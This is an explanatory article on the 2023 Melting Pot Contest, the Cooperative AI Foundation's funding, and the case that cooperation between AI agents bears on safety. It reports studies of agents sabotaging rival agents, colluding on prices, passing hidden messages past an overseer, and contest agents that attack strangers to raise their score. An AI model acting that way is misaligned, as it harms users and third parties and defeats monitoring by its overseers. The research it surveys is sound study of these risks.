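# The NeurIPS 2023 Melting Pot Contest and the Cooperative AI Foundation's research agenda

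## Cooperative AI and the foundation that funds it

The Melting Pot Contest was a 2023 competition in which teams built software agents that had to cooperate with unfamiliar agents in four simple video-game worlds. The Cooperative AI Foundation, a research charity, ran it with researchers from Google DeepMind and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Entries opened on 31 August and final scoring ended on 20 November. The contest was part of that December's NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In the foundation's call for entries, *Melting Pot Contest 2023*, the organisers wrote that they wanted to advance research on cooperation and "build consensus on metrics" for it.

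The contest is part of Cooperative AI, a research field that aims to build AI systems that help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The field has its own vocabulary, a founding paper from 2020 and a dedicated funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation.

### Mixed motives and cooperative intelligence

In a mixed-motive setting, agents have different goals but can achieve part of them together, so they can gain by cooperating but may be tempted not to. For example, two people haggling over a used car would both rather trade than walk away, but each wants a different price, and either may hold out so long that the sale falls through. A social dilemma is a mixed-motive setting in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if everyone does. Housemates who share a kitchen can each save time by leaving the washing-up to the others, but if they all do so, they run out of clean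 pans.

The organisers wanted to measure how well agents handle such situations, an ability they called cooperative intelligence. *Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024), their report on the competition, defines it as an agent's ability to achieve its goals in ways that also promote social welfare, across many environments and partners. The wording is based on *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter sought a formal, objective definition of machine intelligence that would also work as a practical test. They informally defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments.

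Trivedi and colleagues changed Legg and Hutter's definition in two ways. They included a range of other agents as well as environments, since an agent that does well with familiar partners may do badly with strangers in the same environment. The more important change was the condition about social welfare. An agent that prospers in every environment by stealing from others would score well on Legg and Hutter's definition and badly on the new one. Trivedi and colleagues measured social welfare as the sum of all players' returns, where a return is the total reward a player collects in a game. They chose the sum for simplicity and mention alternatives that give more weight to the worst-off. A sum does not reflect how returns are distributed, so one rich player and six poor ones can count as highly as seven who share equally.

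Turning the definition into a score is difficult, and the Cooperative AI Foundation concedes that researchers have yet to define the relevant skills fully. One approach is to build the welfare condition into the choice of tests. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), the paper on the successor contest, uses only settings where an agent performs well if and only if it takes up chances for mutual gain, so the quality of the measure depends on how well those settings are selected.

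### "Open Problems in Cooperative AI"

The research programme goes back to *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), which eight researchers from the University of Oxford, DeepMind and the University of Waterloo wrote for a workshop at NeurIPS 2020. They argued that AI researchers had put too much of their effort into games of pure conflict. The celebrated successes in backgammon, chess, go, two-player poker and StarCraft all came in two-player zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss and the players therefore have no reason to cooperate. Researchers have good technical reasons to study such games, because the strategy that guarantees the best worst case is also an equilibrium strategy, and a computer can find it efficiently by linear programming.

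Dafoe and colleagues supported the complaint with two pieces of evidence. First, there are 144 distinct games in which two players each have two options and rank the four outcomes from best to worst, and in the overwhelming majority the players have some interest in common. With a third player, pure conflict almost disappears, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces. Second, the researchers used keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma" to sort papers on multi-agent problems, then analyzed citations to them. Papers in machine learning and reinforcement learning (the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and reward) gave around 10–15% of their multi-agent citations to work on conflicting interests, compared with 2% for economics and 4% for other multi-agent research.

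Neither piece of evidence settles the matter alone. A count of possible games does not show how often each kind arises in life, and Dafoe and colleagues say only that they believe pure conflict is rare. They describe the keyword method as a rough proxy, though it does show a tilt relative to neighbouring fields. They also noticed that reinforcement learning research was already moving towards games in which all players share one goal, such as the card game Hanabi. They wanted more work on games with mixed motives, because problems of trust and broken promises arise only there.

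Most of the paper is about the capabilities that cooperation requires, which fall into four groups. The first is understanding. Suppose two researchers are choosing what to work on. One strictly prefers problem C, and the other is happy with C or D as long as they work together. If the second does not know the first's preference, she may pick D, and they end up working apart even though their interests hardly conflict. She would only need to know the first's preference to avoid this. Dafoe and colleagues use "understanding" broadly, to include behaviour that has adapted to other agents through learning or evolution, without explicit reasoning about them.

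Communication helps when knowing each other's preferences is not enough for players to cooperate. In Stag Hunt, two hunters earn 1 each if both go for the stag and 0 if they hunt hare, but a hunter who goes for the stag alone gets −1.2. Each may know this and still choose hare out of caution. If one announces "stag" and the other believes it, both want to follow through. Communication helps much less when interests conflict. In Chicken, two drivers head for each other. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5, so each has reason to bluff and to pretend not to hear the other.

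Some problems persist even when players have perfect information and can talk as much as they like, and solving them requires commitment. The usual example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a social dilemma. In the version Dafoe and colleagues use, two players get 1 point each if both cooperate and 0 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. Each player gets half a point more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect and get 0 instead of 1. One player can solve this by binding herself to cooperate if and only if the other does. Her partner then gets 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects. An unconditional promise would not work, because he could still defect and get 1.5.

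Institutions, the fourth group, are the rules and norms that make such arrangements possible. They range from conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, to courts and constitutions. Conventions can grow into formal rules, as in a file-sharing network where users at first refuse to share with people who do not share back, and the operators later write that rule into the software by slowing down anyone who shares nothing. Dafoe and colleagues cite a conjecture by the political scientist James Fearon that designing institutions, which changes the game itself, is the harder and more important kind of cooperation problem.

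To measure progress, Dafoe and colleagues called for training environments and tasks in which cooperative capabilities are "crucial to success, non-trivial, learnable, and measurable". They left building such tests to later work. This is difficult because, unlike a chess result, a high score in a mixed-motive game is not enough to show the skill being tested. An agent can earn one by finding a bargain that suits everybody or by exploiting its partners. Dafoe and colleagues warned of a related difficulty, that the skills of cooperation are hard to separate from those of coercion.

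### The foundation and its money

In May 2021 four of the paper's authors joined Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield in a commentary in the journal *Nature*, "Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground". They argued that cooperative intelligence is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research, according to *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021), a summary from Larson's department at Waterloo, the Cheriton School of Computer Science. The case for a special fund depends heavily on this forecast, because a charity would have little to add if agents became good cooperators simply by becoming more capable.

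The commentary also announced the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. According to an early version of its website, the foundation started with a $15 million commitment from the Center on Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss nonprofit concerned with the quality of life of future generations. The funder is now called Macroscopic Ventures. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), whose president is Allan Dafoe, credits the 2020 paper with leading to the foundation's creation. Dafoe, Horvitz and Hadfield were on the first list of prospective trustees, along with Dario Amodei, now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Hadfield chairs the board today. *CAIF Appoints First CEO* (Fernández Ashman, 2026) announced that Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute would become the foundation's first chief executive in October 2026.

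The foundation's mission is to support research that improves the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI "for the benefit of all". By advanced AI it means today's best systems and also those of the next 10 to 20 years. It judges proposals by three criteria, which many philanthropic organisations share:

- Importance: whether the work is likely to contribute to the cooperative intelligence of advanced systems. A result that specialists admire may fail this test.
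- Neglectedness: whether someone would do the work anyway. Where several groups are racing to solve the same problem, money for one more changes little.
- Tractability: whether the area lends itself to progress.

It also favors differential progress, meaning faster progress on skills that help cooperation than on skills that are just as useful for coercion or deception.

The foundation's first large grant, $500,000 for 2021 to 2025, went to Vincent Conitzer at Carnegie Mellon University to set up the Foundations of Cooperative AI Lab (FOCAL), which works on the decision theory and game theory of cooperation between advanced machines. Jakob Foerster's group at Oxford received £166,370 for work on agents that learn alongside other learners. Later grants focused more on language models and measurement. Natasha Jaques and Sergey Levine received $450,000 to study cooperation and negotiation in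 large language models, and a Michigan team received $347,424 to develop ways of measuring cooperation among competing algorithms. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) listed twelve grants that December. The nine in dollars add up to about $2.7 million, and the other three, in pounds and euros, are smaller. After more than three years, the published research grants therefore came to roughly a fifth of the original commitment.

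The Cooperative AI Foundation revised its funding rules for 2025. Its *Research Grants 2025* call gave top priority to understanding and evaluating both the capabilities that bear on cooperation and the propensities, or what a system tends to do as opposed to what it can do. The call was also narrower in scope than the 2020 paper "Open Problems in Cooperative AI". The foundation was much less interested in settings where all agents share a goal, and it considered some applications too narrow, such as coordination between autonomous vehicles, although self-driving cars had been the 2020 paper's first illustration.

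The same call introduced an early-career track, with budgets of up to £100,000. The Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) reported that the track's first grant, of 639,830 Swedish kronor (about £50,000), went to Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, to develop practical ways of measuring coercive capabilities in AI systems. The project addresses a concern from the 2020 paper that a system able to make credible promises can also make credible threats. The foundation also funds training. According to the foundation's *Announcing the 2026 Cooperative AI PhD Fellows* (2026), it chose 14 doctoral fellows that year from 240 applicants.

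The Cooperative AI Foundation launched by far its largest funding call on 11 June 2026. *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offered up to $10 million, two-thirds of the founding commitment, in grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million. Schmidt Sciences is a philanthropic organisation, ARIA is a British government agency for research funding, and Google's charitable arm also supported the call. The call addresses the risk from large populations of AI agents that many different parties build and deploy. Applicants could propose realistic test environments, studies of how networks of agents behave and fail, stress tests of the systems that handle agents' identity and reputation, or methods of oversight. The partners expected to name the recipients in autumn 2026. As of 26 October, the foundation had not announced any awards on its blog.

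### The contest within the programme

The foundation had listed among its planned activities grants for new benchmark environments and "metrics of cooperative success", and hosting tournaments. The Melting Pot Contest combined the two. It offered $10,000 in prizes, up to $50,000 in computing credits for teams that lacked the means to train agents, and $10,000 in travel grants for people from underrepresented groups. The foundation also supported the contest with a $134,175 grant to Dylan Hadfield-Menell's group at MIT, about a quarter of what FOCAL received. Google DeepMind, whose researchers had built the underlying Melting Pot software, was the other sponsor.

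Of the four groups of capabilities, the contest tested understanding most directly. In some trials, the strangers cooperated until another player defected on them once, then retaliated for the rest of the game. In others, they put up with two defections before retaliating. A newcomer could judge them only by their behaviour. Institutions appeared only in informal forms, since no game had a vote, a court or a central authority. In one game, up to sixteen players plant berries, and newcomers could join strangers who had already settled on a colour. In another, players depend on somebody cleaning a river and may punish those who never do.

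The contest left out most of what Dafoe and colleagues meant by communication. The rules barred agents from exchanging messages, so they could not announce "stag", negotiate or lie in words, and could signal only through moves that others saw. Whether the contest tested commitment is less clear. The foundation's list of grants includes "enforcement/commitment" among the capabilities tested. "Enforcement" is fair, since agents could punish defectors and so give others a reason to cooperate. But the games gave an agent no way to bind itself in advance, which the conditional promise in the Prisoner's Dilemma requires. The contest's successor, the 2024 Concordia Contest, added conversation, using agents that choose their actions by querying a large language model.

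The groups that set the agenda, spent the money and judged the results overlap a good deal. The table gives the positions the foundation lists for their members, some of which they took up after 2023.

| Person | Position with the foundation | Grant from the foundation | Role in the 2023 contest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vincent Conitzer | Adviser | $500,000 | Advisory board |
| Jakob Foerster | Adviser | £166,370 (joint) | Advisory board |
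| Natasha Jaques | Adviser | $450,000 (joint) | Advisory board |
| Akbir Khan | Affiliate | £10,000 | Organiser |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | None listed | $134,175 | Organiser |
| Joel Leibo (Google DeepMind) | Adviser | None listed | Organiser |
| Jesse Clifton (Macroscopic Ventures) | Trustee | None listed | Organiser |
| Lewis Hammond | Research director | None listed | Organiser |

Leibo also co-wrote the 2020 paper, as did Thore Graepel. Graepel had returned to Google DeepMind by the time he became a trustee of the Cooperative AI Foundation, according to the foundation's *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025). The following year, Google DeepMind became a partner in the foundation's $10 million call.

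Such overlap is common in a young field with few specialists, and the foundation has a policy for it. Advisers and affiliates may apply for grants, and external reviewers then play an important part in assessing their applications. This policy covers funding decisions but does not make the contest's definition of cooperation, or its scoring, more independent of the people who proposed the field. All eight people in the table also co-wrote the contest report, so its favourable judgements deserve more caution than its admissions of what went wrong.

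## The argument that cooperation between AI systems bears on safety

Most research on AI safety concerns a single system. It asks how to make that system act as its principal wants, where the principal is the person or organisation it works for. Researchers call this problem alignment. The case for Cooperative AI as safety research is that alignment would leave some dangers in place, and that work on cooperation can reduce them. It has four premises:

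1. Advanced AI will act as many agents that serve different people and organisations.
2. Agents that each serve their own principal faithfully can still produce a bad joint outcome.
3. The skill to avoid such outcomes does not come automatically with general capability.
4. Research can advance that skill without advancing harmful skills equally.

If either of the first two claims is false, there is little danger to reduce, and if the third is false, the danger should shrink without special effort. The fourth matters more, because if it is false the research could do harm.

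### Many agents, many principals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), the foundation's first technical report, gave several reasons to expect large populations of agents. Software is easy to copy, so a company that has trained one model can run millions of instances of it. Agents that act and adapt without waiting for a human also have a competitive advantage, and the more agents there are, the more often they will interact. Groups of advanced agents were still rare in early 2025. By November 2026, *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) could cite products that let several people's agents add dishes to one group food order or work side by side in a team's chat channel.

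The argument assumes that AI systems will have peers to cooperate with, but one system may pull so far ahead that it has none. This would undermine the argument only if that system pursued a single set of goals everywhere. Safety would then depend on what those goals were, and research on cooperation between agents would help very little. If one company's model merely captures the whole market, its copies will still work for customers who want different things. For example, a buyer's agent and a seller's agent can run on the same model and disagree about the price.

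### How faithful agents reach a bad result

Suppose two firms each instruct an agent to earn as much as possible for it. Each agent can share its firm's market data with the other, which lowers its own firm's earnings by 1 point and raises the other firm's by 2. If neither shares, each firm earns 1. If both share, each earns 2. If only one shares, its firm earns 0 and the other earns 3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used the same payoffs to test language models.

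Each agent earns more for its firm by withholding, whether or not the other agent shares. The firm earns 3 instead of 2 if the other agent shares, and 1 instead of 0 if the other agent withholds. Both agents therefore withhold, and each firm earns 1, although each would have earned 2 if both agents had shared. Neither agent has disobeyed or misunderstood its instructions, so making them more obedient would not change the outcome. One firm cannot solve the problem alone by telling its agent to share, because the other agent would still withhold and the first firm would earn 0.

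Hammond and colleagues call this outcome conflict, a word they use for any case where agents with different goals miss a result that would be better for some and worse for none. It is one of their three types of failure, and they give cases of each:

- **Miscoordination** is failure among agents that have the same goal. The researchers trained one language model on American driving rules, under which cars pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations. Without the special training, the models failed in only 2 of 40.
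- **Conflict** occurred in a 2024 test of 15 language models, in which groups of agents shared a fishing lake, a pasture or a limit on pollution. Even with the most advanced models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs.
- **Collusion** is cooperation that harms somebody else. German petrol stations began to adopt price-setting algorithms widely in 2017. Adoption raised profit margins by 28% in markets with two competitors, which suggests that the algorithms had learned not to undercut each other.

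*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) provides more recent evidence from experiments on groups of Claude models. In one experiment, researchers asked three copies of the same model to convert a piece of server software from Python, gave each a different target language, and did not tell them about one another. Over four hours, the agents discovered one another, assumed that the interference with their work was deliberate, and began to sabotage each other. They disabled rivals' accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down competing processes, and disguised their own code as another agent's.

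These fights started because the agents obeyed incompatible instructions, as the second premise predicts. But an employer who asks for a software conversion does not want its agent to write malware against colleagues, so the sabotage was also a failure of alignment in the ordinary sense. Another of Anthropic's experiments is closer to a pure social dilemma. Agents had to get their jobs through a system with limited capacity, and each began to query it up to 30 times a second. In one run they sent 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs. The researchers think this happened partly because copies of one model tend to make the same choice at the same moment.

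Paliskara and colleagues tested the premise on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba, using everyday tasks such as sharing a computing budget or the money for a group meal. In all four of their environments, the group did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everyone. Opposed interests explain only part of the difference. Dividing a task among agents also creates more messages to read, and many of the failed food orders succeeded once the researchers stopped agents from ordering before they had read their messages.

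A critic can accept all this and still say that aligning a single system should come first. Hammond and colleagues concede that making even one advanced system safe is far from a solved problem, that problems with several agents are strictly more complex, and that aligned agents can do little if their principals are bitterly opposed. Their best answer is that single-agent and multi-agent safety are hard to separate. Many plans for controlling a powerful AI system use a second AI system to check it, and such a plan fails if the two collude. This is a good reason to study collusion early, but it gives less support to making agents better at bargaining, because an agent with the wrong goals is more dangerous if it negotiates well.

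### Whether capable agents learn to cooperate anyway

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become rarer as AI systems get better at communicating and reasoning about others, but they do not expect this of conflict and collusion, which arise from incentives and may get worse as systems become more capable. The third premise is therefore mainly about agents with mixed motives.

*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) tested whether models that reason more cooperate more. In its public goods game, four players each decide whether to keep their points or put them in a pot. The pot doubles and the players split it equally, so every point contributed returns two points to the group but only half a point to the contributor. OpenAI's GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. When the researchers made it reason through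 15 steps first, it contributed in a third of trials.

They then compared ordinary models with models built to reason at length before answering. The table shows how many times each model cooperated in 100 trials of a one-shot prisoner's dilemma.

| Developer | Without extended reasoning | With extended reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o: 95 | o1: 16 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash: 96 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 3 |
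| DeepSeek | V3: 3 | R1: 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet: 100 | Same model, extended thinking: 96 |

Reasoning lowered cooperation in all four model families, but by very different amounts. Claude barely changed, and DeepSeek's V3 hardly ever cooperated even without reasoning, so other features of a model's training must also matter a great deal.

A player who wants only points should defect in a one-shot game, so defecting there is not evidence of poor skill. The repeated games are better evidence of skill. Over ten rounds of the public goods game, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned an average of 3,932 points, while groups of four o1 agents earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its partners by free-riding on them, but groups with more o1 agents earned less in total. Li and Shirado had told the models only that future interactions were uncertain, so the o1 agents may not have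 inferred that they would meet the same partners again. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) also found that reasoning models became free-riders in repeated public goods games.

By 2026 the contrast between the two kinds of model had largely disappeared. Tewolde and colleagues found that recent models consistently defected in one-shot social dilemmas, whether or not reasoning was switched on. The models were instructed to pursue selfish goals, so they were following instructions when they defected, as in the example of the two firms.

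*CoopEval* mainly examined which changes to a game would lead the same selfish agents to cooperate. Six language models played one another in four social dilemmas, first unaltered and then with one of several cooperation mechanisms added. In theory, each mechanism makes cooperation a stable choice for players who care only about their own payoff. In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, written for the foundation, Tewolde reported the average results on a scale where 0 is the outcome if everyone defects and 1 is the cooperative outcome.

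| Mechanism | What it adds to the game | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 0.072 |
| Reputation, longer record | New partners each round, with a record of their past play and of their former partners' play | 0.227 |
| Reputation, shorter record | New partners each round, with a record of their own recent play | 0.321 |
| Repetition | The same partners for many rounds | 0.587 |
| Mediation | A third party that acts for any player who delegates to it | 0.695 |
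| Contracts | Agreed payments between players that depend on what they do | 0.801 |

The example of the two firms shows why contracts work. Suppose they agree that a firm must transfer 2 points to the other if it alone withholds its data. A firm that withholds while the other shares now gets 3 − 2 = 1, and the firm that shared gets 0 + 2 = 2. Whatever the other firm does, a firm gets 2 points for sharing and 1 for withholding, so a purely selfish agent shares.

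A mediator can achieve the same result without payments. It announces that it will share on behalf of both firms if both delegate to it, and will withhold on behalf of a firm that delegates alone. An agent that delegates then never does worse than one that withholds, and if both delegate, each firm earns 2.

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which models that earned more became more common. Without a mechanism, this selection eliminated GPT-4o, the only model that sometimes cooperated, and the score fell to 0.021. With repetition, mediation or contracts, the score rose above 0.99.

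These results lend some support to the view that better institutions would be enough, since changing the rules changed the behaviour of the same agents. But somebody has to design and enforce the rules, and in the experiment the game itself carried out the payments. Reputation, the mechanism most like an open market where strangers meet, did worst. Tewolde suggests that the agents found the histories hard to interpret and had no way to agree on a norm for judging them. The objection that better institutions would be enough weakens the case for training cooperative agents, which the Melting Pot Contest set out to encourage. It does not threaten Cooperative AI as a whole, because the 2020 agenda already counted institutions among the field's subjects.

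The alternative hope is that greater capability will be enough, and some of Anthropic's findings suggest it might be. In the fight over the server software, all three agents agreed to a truce in 98% of runs with the recent model Mythos 5, while most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Mythos 5 was also much better at pooling information. The researchers gave four agents partly different facts about a decision, so that the evidence they all shared favoured the wrong option. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups of other models, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

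Even so, Anthropic concluded that greater intelligence does not naturally lead to coordination. Agents running its most capable models often locked their rivals out first and made peace afterwards. When up to 80 agents had to build a computer game together, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided the clashes of earlier models mainly by rarely touching each other's files. Of the five models tested, only Sonnet 5 both shared files and got most of its changes accepted. Anthropic also trained newer models to behave differently from older ones, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement came from capability. The evidence supports a modest form of the third premise, that capability helps with some cooperation problems but cannot be relied on to solve the rest.

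### Promises, threats and collusion

The fourth premise has the least support, and the difficulty is clearest with credible commitment. An agent can make trustworthy promises if it can bind itself to a course of action and convince others that it has done so. For example, it could guarantee that it will erase private information after using it, which no human adviser can do.

The same ability makes threats believable. Suppose an agent can make a firm lose 5 points by giving up 1 of its own, and demands 4 points not to do so. The firm can safely refuse, because once it has refused, the agent would only lose a point by attacking. But if the agent runs a program that attacks automatically unless the firm pays, the firm loses 4 by paying and 5 by refusing, so it pays. Hammond and colleagues add that extortion can also depend on a credible promise, since ransomware victims are more willing to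 pay if they trust the hacker to restore their data. Their most serious example is the Soviet Union's Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", built to guarantee nuclear retaliation if the country's leaders were incapacitated. It deterred attack because it was automatic and largely irrevocable, but this also left little chance to correct a mistake.

Cooperation can do harm without any threats if the agents cooperate against people. Anthropic put three to eight agents in a simulated market, where each sold goods bought at the same wholesale price and tried to maximise its own profit. Given a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When the researchers removed all direct communication, the agents still matched prices to the penny by watching a public list. Cutting off communication may therefore not be enough to prevent collusion, although some researchers have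 proposed it as a safeguard for AI systems that supervise one another. In a 2024 experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages to another model 26% of the time without an equally capable overseer noticing.

Whether collusion of this kind counts as cooperative intelligence depends on whose welfare is counted, because the definition requires agents to promote social welfare. The 2023 contest added up the players' returns, and a sum like that would leave out customers who pay too much. Even among players, cooperation can be selective, as with contest agents that cooperated only with their own team. Tewolde accepts the general point and argues that evaluations should identify who benefits and who is harmed, instead of treating more cooperation as safer in itself.

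The Cooperative AI Foundation responds to this dual-use problem by preferring differential progress. It does not promise to avoid every skill that could be misused. Doing so would rule out most of the field, because understanding other agents helps with deception as well as cooperation. Reputation systems may be one tool that favours cooperation. An agent can build a reputation for carrying out threats as well as for keeping promises, but Hammond and colleagues point out that it must then accept the losses from carrying out its threats and escape punishment afterwards. That should make reputation systems more useful to cooperators than to extortionists, though the argument is theoretical.

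The foundation states the idea without giving a way to measure it. A measure would have to compare how much a technique improves joint outcomes with a wide range of partners and how much it improves an agent's ability to coerce, deceive or collude. *CoopEval* measures gains to the players but not harm to outsiders. Tewolde lists collusion and the exploitation of weaker agents as subjects of ongoing work, and the foundation's grant to Sophia Hatz for measuring coercive capabilities addresses part of the second effect. Until researchers can compare the two effects, a funder has to judge case by case whether a project will help cooperation more than coercion.

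## How the 2023 contest scored cooperation, and what won

The contest's organisers scored cooperation using Melting Pot, a collection of multiplayer game worlds in which agents meet strangers. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán et al., 2021) illustrates the idea with self-driving cars. A manufacturer does not know whether its cars will make up most of the traffic or a small minority among human drivers and competitors' cars. The cars must drive well in both cases, and among drivers they never met in training.

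### How a Melting Pot test works

Each test starts from a substrate, a game world and its rules without any players. Contestants could train agents in the contest's four substrates for as long as they liked. The organisers then scored the submitted agents, called focal agents, as they played alongside background agents they had never encountered. A scenario combines a substrate, a set of background agents, and fixed numbers of focal and background players.

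In resident mode, the focal agents are the majority, and the test is whether they keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, they are the minority and have to adapt to how the others behave. Contestants did not know how many of their agents would play in a given test, so they could not rely on a fixed division of labour.

The game Clean Up shows how much scenarios can differ. Seven players earn 1 point for each apple they eat in an orchard. As pollution builds up in a nearby river, apples grow more slowly, and they stop growing once it passes a certain level. A player has to leave the orchard to clean the river, so each would rather eat while others clean. Players can also fire a beam that removes another player for 50 steps (rounds of moves).

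*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes nine scenarios for this game, all of which contestants could study. In one, four focal agents live with three free riders that eat and never clean. The focal agents have to do all the cleaning and still return to the orchard before the free riders eat everything. In another, three focal agents visit four altruists that spend much of their time cleaning and rarely eat, so the visitors serve the group best by eating rather than cleaning. In a third, a single background agent cleans only when at least two other players are cleaning. An agent that always cleans or always eats will therefore do badly in at least one scenario.

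The background agents, or bots, were trained with reinforcement learning. A designer decided how a bot should behave and rewarded it for particular events, such as cleaning the river. For more complicated behaviour, the designer trained one network to carry out several simple goals and wrote a short script to switch between them, such as "clean if others are cleaning". The designers called such a bot a puppet. They then watched candidate bots play 10–30 games and rejected those that did not behave as intended.

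The other three games pose different problems:

| Game | Players | How players earn points | Why their interests conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allelopathic Harvest | 16 | Eating berries: 2 points for a favourite colour, 1 for any other | Berries ripen fastest if everyone plants one colour, but players have different favourites and would rather eat than plant |
| Prisoner's Dilemma in the Matrix: Arena | 8 | Collecting "cooperate" or "defect" tokens, then meeting another player | Defecting always pays more, but two defectors earn less than two cooperators |
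| Territory: Rooms | 9 | Painting walls in their own colour | A player can break into a neighbour's room and take its walls, but broken walls are lost for good |

Territory has the harshest rule of the four games. Two hits from a beam remove a player permanently, and all of that player's walls immediately become free for others to claim.

### From rewards to a ranking

For each scenario, the organisers calculated the focal per-capita return, which is the average reward of the focal agents. They left out what the background agents earned. AIcrowd (2023), the platform that hosted the contest, published the rest of the procedure. Let *r* be a team's focal per-capita return in a scenario, *w* the return of the worst baseline and *b* that of the best. The team's score in that scenario is

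(*r* − *w*) / (*b* − *w*).

The worst baseline scores 0 and the best scores 1, but a team can score below 0 or above 1. The organisers averaged the scenario scores within each game, then averaged the resulting scores across the four games.

Here is an invented example. In one Clean Up scenario, the worst baseline earns 20 points per agent, the best earns 120, and a team's focal agents average 145. The team scores (145 − 20) / (120 − 20) = 1.25. If it scores 0.75 in the only other scenario, its Clean Up score is the average, 1.0. Suppose it also scores 1.9 in Territory, 0.8 in Allelopathic Harvest and 0.7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma. Its final score is the average of the four, 1.1, which is above the best baseline even though the team beat that baseline in only one game.

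The contest report describes the reference range in two ways. In one passage, Trivedi and colleagues take the best and worst scores from the baseline solutions in *Melting Pot 2.0*, which were standard learning algorithms. In another, they take them from an agent that moves at random and an "exploiter", which is trained directly on the test scenario. Under the second description, a score above 1 should mean that a team beat the exploiter. However, exploiters sometimes fail. In the Clean Up scenario with three free riders, the exploiter did no better than the random agent. The standard algorithms were not very strong baselines either, since Agapiou and colleagues had not tuned them carefully.

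The contest attracted over 600 participants in more than 100 teams and ran in three phases. AIcrowd rescheduled the final scoring for 22–28 November, about a week later than first planned.

| Phase | Scenarios | Games played per scenario | Teams | Teams that beat the best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development | 22 public | 4 | 73 | 8 |
| Practice | 12 held-out | 20 | 23 | 8 |
| Final | 51 held-out, including the 12 from practice | 80 | 23 | 8 |

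Each team could enter up to three submissions in the final, and its best one counted. Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond the high score* that eight of the weaker submissions played only 20 games per scenario. The order of the leading teams was fairly secure, since their confidence intervals barely overlapped and the ranking stayed the same when the organisers discarded the highest and lowest quarters of the results.

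### The winning rules

A team called Marlshmallows won without training an agent. It wrote a separate set of rules for each game, watched how they performed and adjusted them. Many of the rules were for telling teammates from strangers. The agents could not exchange messages, so they used positions and movements as signals.

In Clean Up, the focal agents first walked to the west wall and stood side by side. At step 35, the two closest to the water became cleaners, and the others in the line only harvested for the rest of the game. One cleaner left for the orchard if it had recently seen two other players in the water, and the other left if it had seen three. This rule suits the scenario with the altruists, where extra cleaners are no use, but it also leaves the cleaning to any stranger willing to do it.

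In Territory, the focal agents opened with a fixed routine of turning and firing the beam that claims walls, so a neighbour that did not do the same was a stranger. Two focal agents that met later in the game greeted each other by firing the claiming beam once. There were only eight other players to greet, so an agent that fired it more than eight times was also a stranger. The focal agents hunted any stranger they could reach. They calculated the shortest path, kept out of its line of fire and used the delay before it could shoot again. From step 70 they broke through walls to take unclaimed or enemy territory.

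Trivedi and colleagues document an example of this kind of play from a recorded game of Territory, in which two focal agents eliminated the only background agent and then shared the territory peacefully. The researchers do not name the team, but the winners' rules would produce this behaviour. They also describe a milder case from Clean Up, in which focal agents lined up to identify one another and started cleaning so that a reciprocating stranger would join in. The focal agents then left the cleaning to the stranger and ate apples.

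The runners-up had the same aim, although they trained neural networks. Qin, Deng and Deng (2024), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Toward Mixed-Motivation Collaboration*, combined a trained network with strategies they had chosen beforehand. At the start of Territory, their agents painted only the walls in the middle of each of the four directions. They recognised teammates by this shared behaviour and then tried to encroach on everyone else. In Allelopathic Harvest, the agents were meant to mark themselves by turning blue, an unpopular colour, but the team had mixed up the codes for red and blue and did badly in that game. MeltingTeam believed that the ideal strategy in the Prisoner's Dilemma was to cooperate with teammates and defect against strangers. It could not reliably use the images to tell teammates from strangers, so it trained its agents to cooperate with everyone.

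### Why attacking a stranger raised the score

In a hypothetical three-player game of Territory, two focal agents and one background agent each hold 30 painted walls for 1,000 steps. A painted wall gives its owner an average of 0.01 points per step, so each agent earns 30 × 0.01 × 1,000 = 300 points. The focal per-capita return is 300, and the three players together earn 900.

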